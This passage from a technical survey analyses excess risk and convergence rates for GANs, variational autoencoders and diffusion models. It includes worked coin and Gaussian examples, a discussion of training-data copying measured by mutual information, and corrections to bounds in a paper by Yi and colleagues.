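For example, let P be a fair coin that gives 0 or 1, and let the class contain one generator that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1. On these two outcomes, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the difference in the probability of a 1. Both generators are at distance 0.5 from P, so the approximation error is 0.5. If 60 per cent of the sample are ones, the sample is at distance 0.1 from P. Training picks the generator that always outputs 1, since it is at distance 0.4 from the sample and the other is at 0.6. The oracle inequality bounds the chosen generator's distance from P by 0.5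 + 2·0.1 = 0.7, while the true distance is 0.5. The excess risk is 0.5 in the first sense and 0 in the second.

If the class instead contains coins of every bias, training picks the coin that gives a one 60 per cent of the time. The approximation error is then zero, the excess risk is 0.1 in both senses, and the bound is 0.2.

The bound can also be nearly exact. Suppose the class contains only two coins, one with 39 per cent ones and one with 80 per cent. The first is closer to P, at distance 0.11, but the second is slightly closer to the sample, at distance 0.20 compared with 0.21. Training therefore selects the second coin, whose distance from P is 0.30, while the bound is 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.31. This shows that the factor 2 is necessary in general. Schreuder and colleagues point out that the inequality may be loose when the class is very narrow. If the class has a single generator, there is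 nothing to learn and the second kind of excess risk is zero, but the bound still adds twice the sample's distance from P.

The second kind of excess risk is thus at most twice the distance between the sample and its source, however large the class. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, that distance averages at most 1/√n, so a generator that minimises the MMD to 50,000 images has an average excess risk of at most 0.009. The bound is much weaker for the Wasserstein-1 distance in high dimensions. A sample of 50,000 points from the 20-dimensional cube is at least 0.67 from its source, so the inequality adds at least 1.34 to the approximation error.

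### Limited critics and imperfect training

A GAN does not minimise the evaluation distance directly. Its critic can compute only some functions, and training may stop before it reaches the best generator. *An Error Analysis of Generative Adversarial Networks for Learning Distributions* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) adds a term for each problem.

Let H be the class of test functions used for evaluation and F the smaller class that the critic can compute. Suppose the critic can imitate every function in H with an error of at most A at every point. If we replace a test function with its imitation, each of its two averages changes by at most A, so d_H is never more than d_F + 2A. Let ε be the optimisation error, which is how much further the trained generator is from the sample, measured by d_F, than the best generator in the class. Then

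d_H(P, Q̂) ≤ 2A + ε + (smallest d_F between the sample and any generator in the class) + d_H(P, Pₙ).

The sample's distance from P appears only once here because the third term compares the generators with the sample instead of with P.

In the first coin example, suppose we evaluate with 1-Lipschitz functions but the critic's slope is at most ½. Its best approximation to f(x) = x is x/2 + ¼, which is off by ¼ at both points, so A = 0.25. The critic's distances are half the true ones, and the better generator is 0.2 from the sample. With perfect optimisation, ε = 0 and the bound is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If training returns the other generator, ε is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

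### Convergence rates for GANs

Huang and colleagues then let the networks grow with the sample, so that the terms for the critic and the generator shrink at least as fast as the sampling error. They evaluate with a Hölder ball of order β and make these assumptions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from P.
- P lies on a closed, bounded set of dimension d*, possibly with some noise around it.
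- The generator's input noise has a density.
- The critic is a Lipschitz network, and both networks have the sizes that the theorem prescribes.

The expected distance is then of order n^(−β/d*) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger, up to a logarithmic factor, plus the optimisation error and a term for the noise around the set. Without these two additional terms, this is the rate at which the empirical distribution itself approaches P, with the intrinsic dimension d* in place of the number of pixels.

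The generator's term vanishes because the network can turn a single random number into a distribution arbitrarily close to any distribution on n points, once its squared width times its depth is of order n. The generator in the proof is therefore large enough to reproduce its training set almost exactly.

Chakraborty and Bartlett prove nearly the same rate, n^(−β/s) for every s above a somewhat finer measure of intrinsic dimension. They use the whole Hölder ball as the critic, which removes the error from a limited critic, but a GAN with this critic cannot be trained exactly. In one version of their theorem, P must be the output distribution of some smooth generator, and smoother generators need smaller networks. The other version drops this assumption and uses networks with a fixed depth and about n weights. Some of these networks nearly interpolate the training data, but the proof does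 not bound the size of their weights.

Schreuder and colleagues also minimise the IPM directly. They assume that P is the distribution of g(u), where u is uniform on a k-dimensional cube and the map g has Lipschitz constant L. If f is a 1-Lipschitz test function on images, then f(g(u)) is an L-Lipschitz function of u. The error from sampling images is therefore at most L times the error from sampling points in the cube, and the Wasserstein-1 error falls like n^(−1/k) for k above 2. If g and the test functions both have α bounded derivatives, the rate improves to n^(−α/k), but it is never faster than n^(−1/2).

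Their result also covers damaged data. If noise moves the examples by σ on average and an adversary replaces a fraction η of them, the bound grows by L(σ + 2η). With no noise and 1 per cent of the images corrupted, this adds 0.02L. More data would not remove the error caused by the damage, because they prove that in the worst case every method has an error of at least 0.1(σ + η) once the sample is large enough.

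### What no method can beat

A minimax rate describes the smallest error that any method can guarantee for the worst target in a given family. For distributions of intrinsic dimension at most d*, where d* is at least 2β, Chakraborty and Bartlett prove that no method can achieve n^(−β/s) for any s below d*. GANs thus have essentially the best possible rate, but so does the empirical distribution, which requires no training.

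A generator can do better than its training set if the target has a smooth density. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, derives the minimax rate for densities with α derivatives and test functions with β derivatives in d dimensions. It is the larger of n^(−1/2) and

n^(−(α + β)/(2α + d)).

When α = 0, this is n^(−β/d), the rate of the empirical distribution. The table gives the rates in 20 dimensions for total variation, where β = 0, and the Wasserstein-1 distance, where β = 1. The numbers in brackets are the rate factors for 50,000 examples, without constants.

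| Derivatives of the density | Total variation | Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No convergence (1) | n^(−1/20) (0.58) |
| 1 | n^(−1/22) (0.61) | n^(−1/11) (0.37) |
| 10 | n^(−1/4) (0.067) | n^(−11/40) (0.051) |
| 30 | n^(−3/8) (0.017) | n^(−31/80) (0.015) |

According to Huang and colleagues, an ordinary GAN cannot benefit from this smoothness because it fits the empirical distribution, which is not smooth. They recover the faster rate by fitting the GAN to a smoothed version of the sample. The oracle inequality still applies because its proof works for any estimate of P in place of Pₙ. However, for 10 derivatives and the Wasserstein-1 distance, their proof uses a generator whose squared width times depth grows like n^115.

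For densities on an unknown surface of dimension k, the same formula applies with k in place of d. Stéphanovitch combines GAN training with a reconstruction of the surface to construct a generator that reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, simultaneously for all β ≥ 1.

### Variational autoencoders

We can measure the excess risk of any generator with an IPM, but the oracle inequality requires a generator that minimises that IPM between its own distribution and the empirical distribution of the sample. A VAE instead maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so to analyse its excess risk we have to connect reconstruction error to a distance between distributions.

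An autoencoder gives such a connection through transport. Suppose the encoder turns a random image X into a code Z, and a decoder G without randomness turns the code into G(Z). Pairing X with G(Z) is a transport plan, so the Wasserstein-1 distance between real images and reconstructions is at most the average reconstruction error. New images come from Gaussian noise rather than from codes of real images. If G has Lipschitz constant L, this changes the output distribution by at most L times the Wasserstein-1 distance between the codes and the noise. By the triangle inequality,

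W(P, Q̂) ≤ average reconstruction error + L·W(codes, noise).

With a reconstruction error of 3, L = 10 and a mismatch of 0.1, the learned distribution is within 4 of the target. The training loss of the Wasserstein autoencoder (Tolstikhin et al., 2017) also combines a reconstruction error with a penalty on the mismatch between codes and noise. An ordinary VAE instead penalises the code distribution of each image separately.

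Both parts are averages over P, but training uses only a sample from P. One way to account for this is to add the distance between the sample and P. Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025) report in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* that Husain and colleagues did this for Wasserstein autoencoders in 2019, using Weed and Bach's convergence rates.

Another approach uses PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to random choices, such as the encoder's choice of a code. They add a penalty for how far the distribution of that choice is from one fixed before seeing the data. This penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which a VAE's loss already contains. But the existing bounds are incomplete. According to Chen, Zhu and Shkurti, a 2022 result by Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues covers only the reconstruction loss. A 2024 result by Mbacke and colleagues bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance, but only for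 bounded data and a fixed decoder, so it leaves out the error from learning the decoder on the same sample.

Chen, Zhu and Shkurti include the decoder. For training images X₁, …, Xₘ, let KLᵢ be the average divergence between the encoder's distribution for Xᵢ and the noise. Let Iᵢ be the mutual information between Xᵢ and its reconstruction once the code is known. It is zero if the reconstruction carries no information about the training image beyond what is in the code. Their bound is

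E W(P, Q̂) ≤ average reconstruction error on the training set + (R/m)·Σ √(2(KLᵢ + Iᵢ)).

R limits how heavy the tails of the distance between a generated image and an independent real one can be.

This bound cannot give a convergence rate, because their general theorem implies that the right-hand side is never smaller than the average distance between a generated image and an independent real image, which is positive even for a perfect model. If a VAE reproduced the fair coin exactly, its Wasserstein-1 distance would be 0, but two independent tosses differ by 0.5 on average, so the bound would be at least 0.5 for any amount of data. The bound is more useful as a guide to training. The VAE loss already keeps KLᵢ small but does not constrain Iᵢ, so they propose adding a penalty on the decoder.

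### From score error to distance in diffusion models

Diffusion models have much stronger guarantees. They depend on the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data at a given noise level. Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score, because the score at xₜ is minus the average noise given xₜ, divided by √(1 − ᾱₜ). With the exact score and the right starting distribution, running the noising process backwards in continuous time would reproduce P.

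Two steps turn an error in the score into a total variation distance:

1. Run the reverse process once with the exact score and once with the learned score, from the same starting distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs is at most half the average squared score error, weighted by the speed at which noise enters and added up over all noise levels.
2. Apply Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most √(KL/2).

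A total weighted score error of 0.02 thus gives a divergence of at most 0.01 and a total variation of at most 0.07.

There are two more sources of error. Generation starts from pure noise, while the fully noised data still contain a trace of the images. It also usually stops slightly before all the noise is gone, because the score can grow without limit as the noise vanishes. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (2026) bounds the total variation by the sum of the three errors. For a density with α derivatives, stopping when the remaining noise has variance t costs about t^(α/2). The score error contributes about n^(−1/2)·t^(−d/4), which grows as t shrinks. The two are equal at

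t = n^(−2/(2α + d)),

where both are n^(−α/(2α + d)), the minimax rate for total variation. With one derivative, two dimensions and 10,000 examples, t is 0.01 and both errors are 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Adding noise for longer reduces the error from the starting distribution, but Chen, Zhu and Shkurti show that it can increase the error from the generator. The generator term in their bound for diffusion models grows with the length of the noising process. With 200 training points on a two-dimensional spiral, the best results came at lengths between 0.4 and 0.6, where the standard length is 1. With 16 training images from MNIST or CIFAR-10, their bound was lowest near 0.8, but the estimated divergence and likelihood on test images did not show the same trade-off.

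A bound on total variation also bounds other IPMs. If no test function in F varies by more than D, then d_F is at most D times the total variation. *Vocabulary-size-independent Convergence of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a bound of this form for diffusion models that generate sequences of symbols. The bound applies to any IPM, including the Wasserstein-1 distance and MMD, with a constant that depends on the function class.

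For continuous data, bounding the Wasserstein-1 distance through total variation loses accuracy, because total variation penalizes small and large displacements equally. *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) explains that score errors at different noise levels contribute unequally to the Wasserstein-1 error. It therefore trains a separate network for each range of noise levels, with smaller networks for the noisier ranges.

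### The best current rates for diffusion models

Oko and colleagues proved the first of the main results in 2023. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises the result as showing that diffusion models come close to the minimax rate in total variation if the density is smooth, stays above a positive constant on a cube, and is especially well behaved near the cube's boundary. They also come close to the minimax rate in the Wasserstein-1 distance if separate networks handle separate ranges of noise. The exponents match those in the table above, up to small losses.

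These rates cannot improve by much without further assumptions, so later work has mainly weakened the conditions:

- Zhang and colleagues removed the positive lower bound on the density in 2024, but with a kernel-based estimate of the score instead of a neural network.
- Cai and Li obtained minimax rates in 2025 for samplers that add no fresh noise during generation.
- *Deep Bootstrap* (2026) proves the minimax rate in total variation, up to logarithms, for models that generate data conditional on an input, without extra smoothness near the boundary.
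- *Diffusion Score Estimation with Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives a complete total variation bound for shallow networks, in which the cost of stopping early is proportional to the stopping time.

The total variation results do not apply if images lie exactly on a low-dimensional surface. The output of a diffusion model that stops early has a density, so it gives the surface probability zero, and its total variation distance from the target is 1. Smoother IPMs avoid this problem. Stéphanovitch cites two 2024 papers, by Tang and Yang and by Azangulov and colleagues, that prove diffusion models reach the minimax rate on such surfaces for the Wasserstein distance and for Hölder IPMs.

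### What the bounds leave out

The largest gap is optimisation. Huang and colleagues include the optimisation error ε in their theorem but cannot say how large it is, and they expect it to grow with the size of the networks. Some analyses account for the training algorithm. Jiao and colleagues describe complete guarantees for regression, using networks made of many parallel parts and a modified form of gradient descent. They list the extension to applications such as generative models as an open problem. For diffusion models, *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* reports a 2023 proof that gradient descent on the noise-prediction loss can learn a mixture of two round Gaussians from a random start, though real images are much more complicated than this mixture.

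The networks in the proofs are also unrealistic. The GAN rate depends on d* alone, but the critic's width times its depth grows like n^(d/(2d*)), where d is the number of pixel values in an image. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels with d* = 20, that is about n^307. Chakraborty and Bartlett warn that the constants in their theorem may grow exponentially with d. The minimax results for diffusion models on surfaces require about log n separately trained networks, while the model of Ho and colleagues uses one network for all noise levels.

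The rates for GANs assume a low intrinsic dimension, while those for diffusion models mostly assume a smooth density, so comparing them does not show which kind of model is better. Each rate also describes the worst target distribution in its family, so a faster rate under stronger assumptions is little help in predicting how well a model will do on a particular set of photographs.

A generator can satisfy most of these GAN bounds by copying its training set. Schreuder and colleagues require new samples to differ from the training data, and they enforce this by admitting only continuous generators on a cube. The outputs of such a generator form a connected set, so they cannot consist of n separate points. But a continuous generator can still map almost all of its noise inputs to training images and use the rest to move between them, so nearly all of its outputs are copies.

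## Excess risk with test functions that see the training set

A generator that replays its training set samples from the empirical distribution Pₙ, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between Pₙ and the target P goes to zero as n grows. If P is uniform on [0, 1], the distance averages about 0.031 for 100 training points and 0.003 for 10,000.

Yi and colleagues respond by using test functions g(x, S) that take both a sample x and the training set S. An ordinary test function f(x) takes only the sample, so its value can't depend on whether the sample is also in the training data.

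### Comparing pairs instead of samples

Let S contain n independent draws from P, let z be a sample from the generator trained on S, and let x be a fresh draw from P, independent of S. The excess risk is

sup over g in F of |E g(z, S) − E g(x, S)|,

where F contains every function that is continuous in both the sample and the training set. The averages run over S as well as over z and x. The best model, with excess risk zero, is one that outputs fresh draws from P whatever training set it received.

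This is still an IPM, but it compares the joint distribution of (z, S) with that of (x, S), where x and S are independent.

For example, suppose the target is a fair coin, the training set S is a single toss, and the generator repeats that toss. Over many training sets, the generated sample z and the target sample x are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so any function of the sample alone has the same average for both. But let g(x, S) be 1 if the sample matches the training toss and −1 if it doesn't. Its average is 1 for (z, S) and 0 for (x, S).

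To separate two kinds of error, Yi and colleagues bring in a second training set S′, drawn independently of S and z:

E g(z, S) − E g(x, S) = [E g(z, S) − E g(z, S′)] + [E g(z, S′) − E g(x, S)].

The supremum of the first bracket is their "generalization error". It measures how much a generated sample depends on the data behind it. In the second bracket, neither sample depends on the training set beside it, so only the distributions of z and x matter. Write Q_S for the distribution learned from S, and Q̄ for its average over all training sets. The second supremum, their "optimization error", compares Q̄ with P. (It has nothing to do with stopping training early, which the same phrase describes in the GAN bounds.)

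A generator that copies has exactly zero optimization error, because a random member of a random training set is a draw from P. The same is true of a generator that always outputs the first training image. Any penalty for either has to come from the generalization error.

### The mutual-information bound and its constant

The mutual information I(z; S) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distributions of (z, S) and (z, S′). Yi and colleagues use it to bound the generalization error for test functions that average over the training points,

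g(z, S) = (1/n)·Σ f(z, xᵢ), with |f| ≤ M.

The proof has four steps:

1. For any function h, a standard inequality gives E h(z, S) ≤ I(z; S) + log E exp h(z, S′).
2. Let h be λ times g(z, S) minus its average over training sets with z held fixed, for some λ > 0. The left side is then λΔ, where Δ = E g(z, S) − E g(z, S′).
3. With z fixed, h(z, S′) is a sum of n independent terms, each with mean zero and confined to an interval of length 2λM/n. By Hoeffding's lemma, each term adds at most an eighth of the squared length to the logarithm, so the total is at most λ²M²/(2n).
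4. Hence Δ ≤ I/λ + λM²/(2n). The right side is smallest at λ = √(2nI)/M, where it equals M√(2I/n).

Yi and colleagues have the same expression as step 3 in their proof, but their final bound is M√(I/n), without the factor √2. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) proves the corresponding theorem for predictors with the √2, and *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) restates it with the same factor.

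The printed bound is false. Suppose again that the training set is one fair coin toss, and that the generator repeats it with probability 0.6 and outputs the opposite otherwise. The mutual information I is then 0.0201 nats. If the test function f is M for a match and −M for a mismatch, the excess risk is 0.2M. This exceeds the printed bound of 0.142M but not M√(2I), which is 0.2007M.

Their bound on the optimization error also needs repair. They bound it by the larger of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the learned distribution and the target. That can't be right for every M, since the error grows in proportion to M and the divergences don't depend on it. A generator that ignores its data and outputs 1 with probability 0.6 has an error of 0.2M against a fair coin, but the larger divergence is only 0.02. Pinsker's inequality gives a correct version, and the whole bound becomes

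excess risk ≤ M√(2I(z; S)/n) + M√(2KL(Q̄‖P)).

### A Gaussian with a learned mean

Yi and colleagues work through one example in full. The training data are n draws from a d-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1 in each coordinate. The generator computes the sample mean μ̂ and outputs draws from a Gaussian with mean μ̂ and the same variance.

Each coordinate of z has variance 1 + 1/n over all training sets, and variance 1 once S is known. For Gaussians, the mutual information is half the logarithm of that ratio, added up over the coordinates, so

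I(z; S) = (d/2)·log(1 + 1/n).

With d = 10 and n = 100, this is 5·log 1.01 = 0.050 nats. The divergence KL(Q_S‖P) for a given training set is ½‖μ̂ − μ‖², which averages d/(2n) = 0.05. Yi and colleagues give d/n = 0.1 because they omit the ½.

The two numbers almost coincide because of an identity that Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, prove for generators:

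average of KL(Q_S‖P) over training sets = I(z; S) + KL(Q̄‖P).

Here Q̄ is a Gaussian with the same mean as P and variance 1.01, and its divergence from P is 0.00025. The generator's dependence on the particular training set adds 0.04975, which is nearly all of its total error of 0.05.

Yi and colleagues bound the optimization error using the average divergence and the generalization error using the mutual information, so they count the dependence between z and S twice. More importantly, the identity implies that if KL(Q_S‖P) is small on average, then I(z; S) is at least as small. A model that meets this older requirement therefore doesn't need a separate condition against copying.

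### What seeing the training set adds

The definition does not bound the size of the test functions, so by the usual scaling argument the excess risk is either zero or infinite. It is infinite for the Gaussian generator even with a billion training points.

Yi and colleagues use a test function that averages 1/‖x − xᵢ‖² over the training points to show that copying the training data has infinite excess risk. This function is infinite at every training point, so it isn't continuous and doesn't belong to their class of test functions. In one or two dimensions, its expected value at a fresh draw is typically infinite as well, which makes the excess risk infinity minus infinity. Replacing the function with the average of 1/(ε + ‖x − xᵢ‖²) and letting ε shrink to zero fixes both problems. The conclusion about copying is therefore correct, but it also holds for every other imperfect generator.

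Suppose we restrict the class so that the values mean something. Fix an ordinary function class F₀, such as the 1-Lipschitz functions, and require that for each training set S, g(·, S) is a member of F₀. Then

|E g(z, S) − E g(x, S)| ≤ E_S |E_{Q_S} g(·, S) − E_P g(·, S)| ≤ E_S d_{F₀}(Q_S, P).

The first step moves the absolute value inside the average over training sets, and the second uses the definition of the ordinary IPM. So the new excess risk is never larger than the average of the ordinary one over training sets. If g can depend on S in any way, the two are equal, technicalities aside, because g(·, S) can be the witness function for that S. If g cannot depend on S, the excess risk drops to d_{F₀}(Q̄, P).

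The definition averages over training sets before taking the absolute value, so errors from different training sets can cancel. Giving g access to S prevents this. The ordinary average E_S d_{F₀}(Q_S, P) also avoids cancellation, because it takes the absolute value for each training set before averaging.

The table compares copying with the learned-mean Gaussian, for the same target with d = 10 and n = 100.

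| Test functions g(x, S) | Copying | Learned-mean Gaussian | Copying, as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, no bound | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Values between −1 and 1 | 2 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 1-Lipschitz in x | More than 2 | 0.31 | Goes to 0 |
| Averages of f(x, xᵢ), with values of f between −1 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2/n |
| No dependence on S, values between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

With Lipschitz test functions, a generator that copies the training set S scores badly in this example because 100 points are very few for ten dimensions. The ordinary Wasserstein-1 distance already penalizes copying in this way, and the penalty vanishes as the training set grows. With bounded test functions, the penalty remains however large S is. But total variation already imposes it with test functions that don't depend on S, and it gives the same maximum score to a generator that doesn't copy but whose outputs lie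 on a slightly misplaced surface.

The fourth row is the class in the mutual-information bound, and under this class copying does better than the honest generator. Averaging f(z, xᵢ) over the training set amounts to comparing z with one random training point. A copy matches that point with probability 1/n and is otherwise independent of it, so the largest possible difference is 2/n, or 0.00004 with 50,000 training images.

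The mutual information ranks the two generators correctly, since it is infinite for copying and 0.05 for the Gaussian. But it gives only an upper bound on the excess risk, and for copying that bound is infinite while the excess risk is 0.02. The mutual information is therefore a better measure to report than the excess risk when the aim is to penalise copying.

With continuous data, mutual information is infinite even for a generator that is perfect except for one exact copy in every million outputs. The values are more reasonable for digital images, because only finitely many are possible. Gulrajani and colleagues suggest 10^50 as a typical order of magnitude for the number of distinct data points. If all of them were equally likely, a generator that copied 50,000 would have a mutual information of log(10^50/50,000), or about 104 nats, and the generator with one copy per million would have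 about 0.00009 nats.

### The case for the definition

The best argument for the definition is that we can estimate its first bracket without knowing P. Estimating the difference E g(z, S) − E g(z, S′) requires only generated samples, the training set and a held-out set of the same size. For a fixed g, the sampling error doesn't grow with the complexity of a function class.

A natural choice for g is the distance from a sample to its nearest training point. This function is 1-Lipschitz in the sample. Let A be the average distance from generated samples to the nearest held-out point, and B their average distance to the nearest training point. If the generator copies training points, B = 0 and A − B = A. When P is uniform on [0, 1], A is only about 0.005 with n = 100 training points, and it shrinks as n grows.

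Dividing by A solves this. The score 1 − B/A is 1 for every n if the generator copies, and 0 on average if its samples are independent of S. *Learning the Projection onto the Data Support* (Chen and Slepčev, 2026) likewise uses a memorisation score that is based on distance to the training set and is 1 for pure copying. The division multiplies the slope of the test function by 1/A, which is 200 in this example. This factor grows as the data become denser, so the class of test functions effectively becomes stronger and a Lipschitz test can keep penalising copies.

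The same comparison can also be used as a significance test. If the samples don't depend on which images were used for training, the labels "training" and "held-out" are exchangeable, and shuffling them shows how large a difference chance would produce. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) uses this idea to build exact tests for memorisation. Its method also counts the distinct training images the generator has reproduced.

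Mutual information captures every kind of dependence. Pai and colleagues prove a bound for any rule that decides which outputs count as copies of a given training set. On average, a generator's share of such outputs exceeds the share from the averaged model Q̄ by at most √(I/2), where I is the mutual information. For the learned-mean Gaussian, with I = 0.05, the bound is 16 percentage points. To guarantee an excess of at most one percentage point, the mutual information would have to be at most 0.0002 nats.

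Yi and colleagues offered no practical way to estimate I(z; S) for a real model. Pai and colleagues estimate it by training several diffusion models on separately drawn training sets and measuring how far each differs from their mixture. In their experiments on ImageNet, the share of copied images rose with the estimate. Unlike KL(Q̄‖P), the mutual information can be estimated this way without comparing anything to the target, so separating the two terms is useful even though the average divergence already contains both.

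### Generators that can't collapse onto their data

Another approach keeps the same distance but restricts the generator. A generator can send almost all of its noise to training images even if it is continuous. *Statistically Optimal Generative Modeling with Maximum Deviation from the Empirical Distribution* (Vardanyan, Hunanyan and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by requiring the generator G to have a left inverse h with Lipschitz constant L, which recovers the noise from the output, so that h(G(u)) = u. Two noise vectors at distance r must then have outputs at least r/L apart, so the generator can't map a large region of noise to one image.

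A volume argument bounds how often G can nearly copy a training image under this condition. Let the noise u be uniform on the k-dimensional unit cube. If G(u) is within ε of a training image xᵢ, then u is within Lε of h(xᵢ). The n balls of radius Lε around these points have a total volume of at most nV(Lε)^k, where V is the volume of the unit ball, so the probability of a near-copy is at most nV(Lε)^k. With k = 10, L = 1 and 50,000 training images, an output has at most a 1.3 in 100,000 chance of lying within 0.1 of a training image.

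Choosing ε so that the probability is at most one half shows that the average distance to the nearest training image is at least

(1/(2L))·(2Vn)^(−1/k),

or 0.14 in this example. Vardanyan and colleagues prove a slightly smaller bound, which gives 0.11. They state it for the Wasserstein-1 distance from the generator to any distribution on the training points, and the smallest such distance is exactly the average distance to the nearest point. The bound therefore limits the value of the same test function that exposes copying.

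The separation shrinks like n^(−1/k), and no accurate generator can keep a separation of larger order. By the triangle inequality, the distance from a generator to Pₙ is at most its distance to P plus the distance from P to Pₙ. For k above 2, both terms are of order n^(−1/k) when the generator learns at the best possible rate. Vardanyan and colleagues prove that generators with a left inverse can reach this rate if such a generator can approximate the target well. This condition excludes some ordinary cases. For example, the output of a continuous generator on a cube is connected, so it can't exactly reproduce data that fall into separate clusters.

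In practice they train a third network as h and add λ·E‖h(G(u)) − u‖² to the loss of a Wasserstein GAN. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, image quality stayed about the same for λ between 0 and 8. Novelty didn't improve, since the unpenalised GAN didn't seem to be copying training images anyway. The theory shows that the constraint does little harm, but these experiments don't test whether it prevents copying in a GAN that would otherwise copy.

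Chen and Slepčev change the training objective instead. They learn a map T that takes points near the data surface to the surface itself. One loss term keeps training points in place, another keeps outputs close to the data, and a third penalises changes in T along the direction from x to T(x). Sending each input to its nearest training point would satisfy all three almost everywhere, but that map jumps where the nearest training point changes. A smooth approximation of it must be very steep there, which makes the third term large. They report a theorem that, for sufficiently dense data on a connected surface, every smooth minimiser of a version of this objective maps onto a surface close to the true one instead of onto the training points.

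The method generates an image by adding noise to a training image and applying T, so each output starts from a particular training image. The projection removes the noise perpendicular to the surface and keeps the part along it. If the surface has 20 dimensions and the images have 12,288 pixel values, the remaining noise is about 4 per cent as large as the original noise. An output could then lie on the correct surface, between the training images, and still be very close to the image it started from.

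## What this excess risk says about diffusion models

Yi and colleagues developed their definition to study diffusion models. On a finite dataset, the exact minimiser of the noise-prediction loss reproduces the training images, yet networks trained on the same loss can generate new ones.

### The exact minimiser

Training mixes a random training image xᵢ with noise to give xₜ = √ᾱₜ xᵢ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, and the network has to predict ε. Take one noisy image x at step t. Any training image could have produced it, and if xᵢ did, the noise was (x − √ᾱₜ xᵢ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ). The network returns a single prediction for x. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these possible values, each weighted by the probability that xᵢ was the source. Because the noise is Gaussian and all training images are equally likely, that probability is

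wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ))) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − √ᾱₜ xⱼ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱₜ))).

Weights of this form are called a softmax. They are positive and add up to 1, and the closest training images get the largest ones. The exact minimiser is therefore

ε*(x, t) = (x − √ᾱₜ·Σ wᵢ(x)xᵢ) / √(1 − ᾱₜ).

Predicting the noise thus amounts to guessing the clean image, and the best guess is a weighted average of the training images.

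If the training set is just −1 and 1, the guess is tanh(√ᾱₜ x/(1 − ᾱₜ)). For x = 0.2, it is 0.07 when ᾱₜ = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 when ᾱₜ = 0.99. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, describe the same two limits for any dataset. The guess is the mean of all training images when the noise is very strong and the nearest training image when the noise is very weak.

This is why following the minimiser reproduces the data. The last step of generation outputs the guess itself, when the noise variance is only 0.0001 with the settings of Ho and colleagues. If x lies between two training images 10 units apart, 0.001 units from the midpoint, the nearer image gets e^100 times the weight of the other. Almost every starting noise therefore leads to a single training image. ε* gives the exact score of the noised empirical distribution, so running the noising process backwards leads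 to Pₙ instead of P.

### Random sampling

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh noise at every step except the last. Yi and colleagues argue that this noise hides some of what the minimiser reveals about the training set S. Let βₜ be the variance of the noise that step t of the noising process adds, and let R be a bound on the norm of the data. Adding up the information that each step can reveal, they obtain

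I(z; S) ≤ (1 − β₁)R²/(2β₁²) + Σ ᾱₜR²/(2(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)²), summed over t ≥ 2.

With the usual β₁ = 0.0001, the first term is about 5×10⁷ R², and the term for t = 2 is about the same size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between −1 and 1, so R² can be as large as 3,072. After rounding to 256 levels per value, any generator's output can carry at most 3,072·log 256, or about 17,000, nats of information. The bound is therefore far above the value for pure copying.

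The proof also mistakenly multiplies the fresh noise by its variance instead of its standard deviation. Using the standard deviation cancels most of the sum and lowers the whole bound to about 10,000R², which is still about 30 million nats for CIFAR-10.

Even this bound is finite only because the proof assumes the last step adds some noise, but the actual sampler adds none there. Noise of variance 0.0001 would change each pixel value by a little more than one of its 256 levels. A generator could therefore output training images with invisible noise and still satisfy the theorem. Yi and colleagues accept that β₁ is too small in practice for their result to solve the problem.

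### Deterministic sampling

DDIM, a faster sampler, adds no fresh noise, so the output is a fixed function of the starting noise v and the training set. Yi and colleagues assert that the generalization error of the exact minimiser is then infinite. They argue that the mutual information between z and S is infinite once v is known, and they treat this as equal to I(z; S). But since v is independent of S, the correct relation is

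I(z; S) ≤ I(z; S | v).

An infinite upper bound does not show that the quantity it bounds is large. In the paper's own Gaussian example, the generator outputs z = μ̂ + v, so anyone who knows v can subtract it and recover μ̂ exactly. This makes the right-hand side of the bound infinite, but I(z; S) is only 0.05 nats. The same argument would also give every GAN an infinite error.

They also point out that each output is a linear combination of training images. This proves the claim if the number of training points n is at most the dimension d. Weighted averages of n points lie on a flat surface of at most n − 1 dimensions, which then has zero volume. If the target has a density, the surface from an independent training set almost never contains the same output, so the mutual information is infinite. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and linear combinations of that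 many images can produce any image.

A solvable example from Pai and colleagues shows the change at n = d. The data come from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the generator samples from a Gaussian with the training set's covariance, so its outputs can be written as linear combinations of the training points. The mutual information is infinite for n < d and about d²/(4n) for n well above d. With the dimensions and sample size of CIFAR-10, it is about 48 nats.

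The conclusion still holds in practice for the exact minimiser. When n > d, the weights are never exactly 0 or 1, so the mutual information can be finite. But in the example with training points −1 and 1, a noisy value of 1 at variance 0.0001 gives an output within 2e^(−20,000) of 1, which is too close to distinguish from a copy in practice. The minimiser copies with either sampler because its weights concentrate on one image, but a trained network that uses DDIM need not copy.

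### What the trained network did

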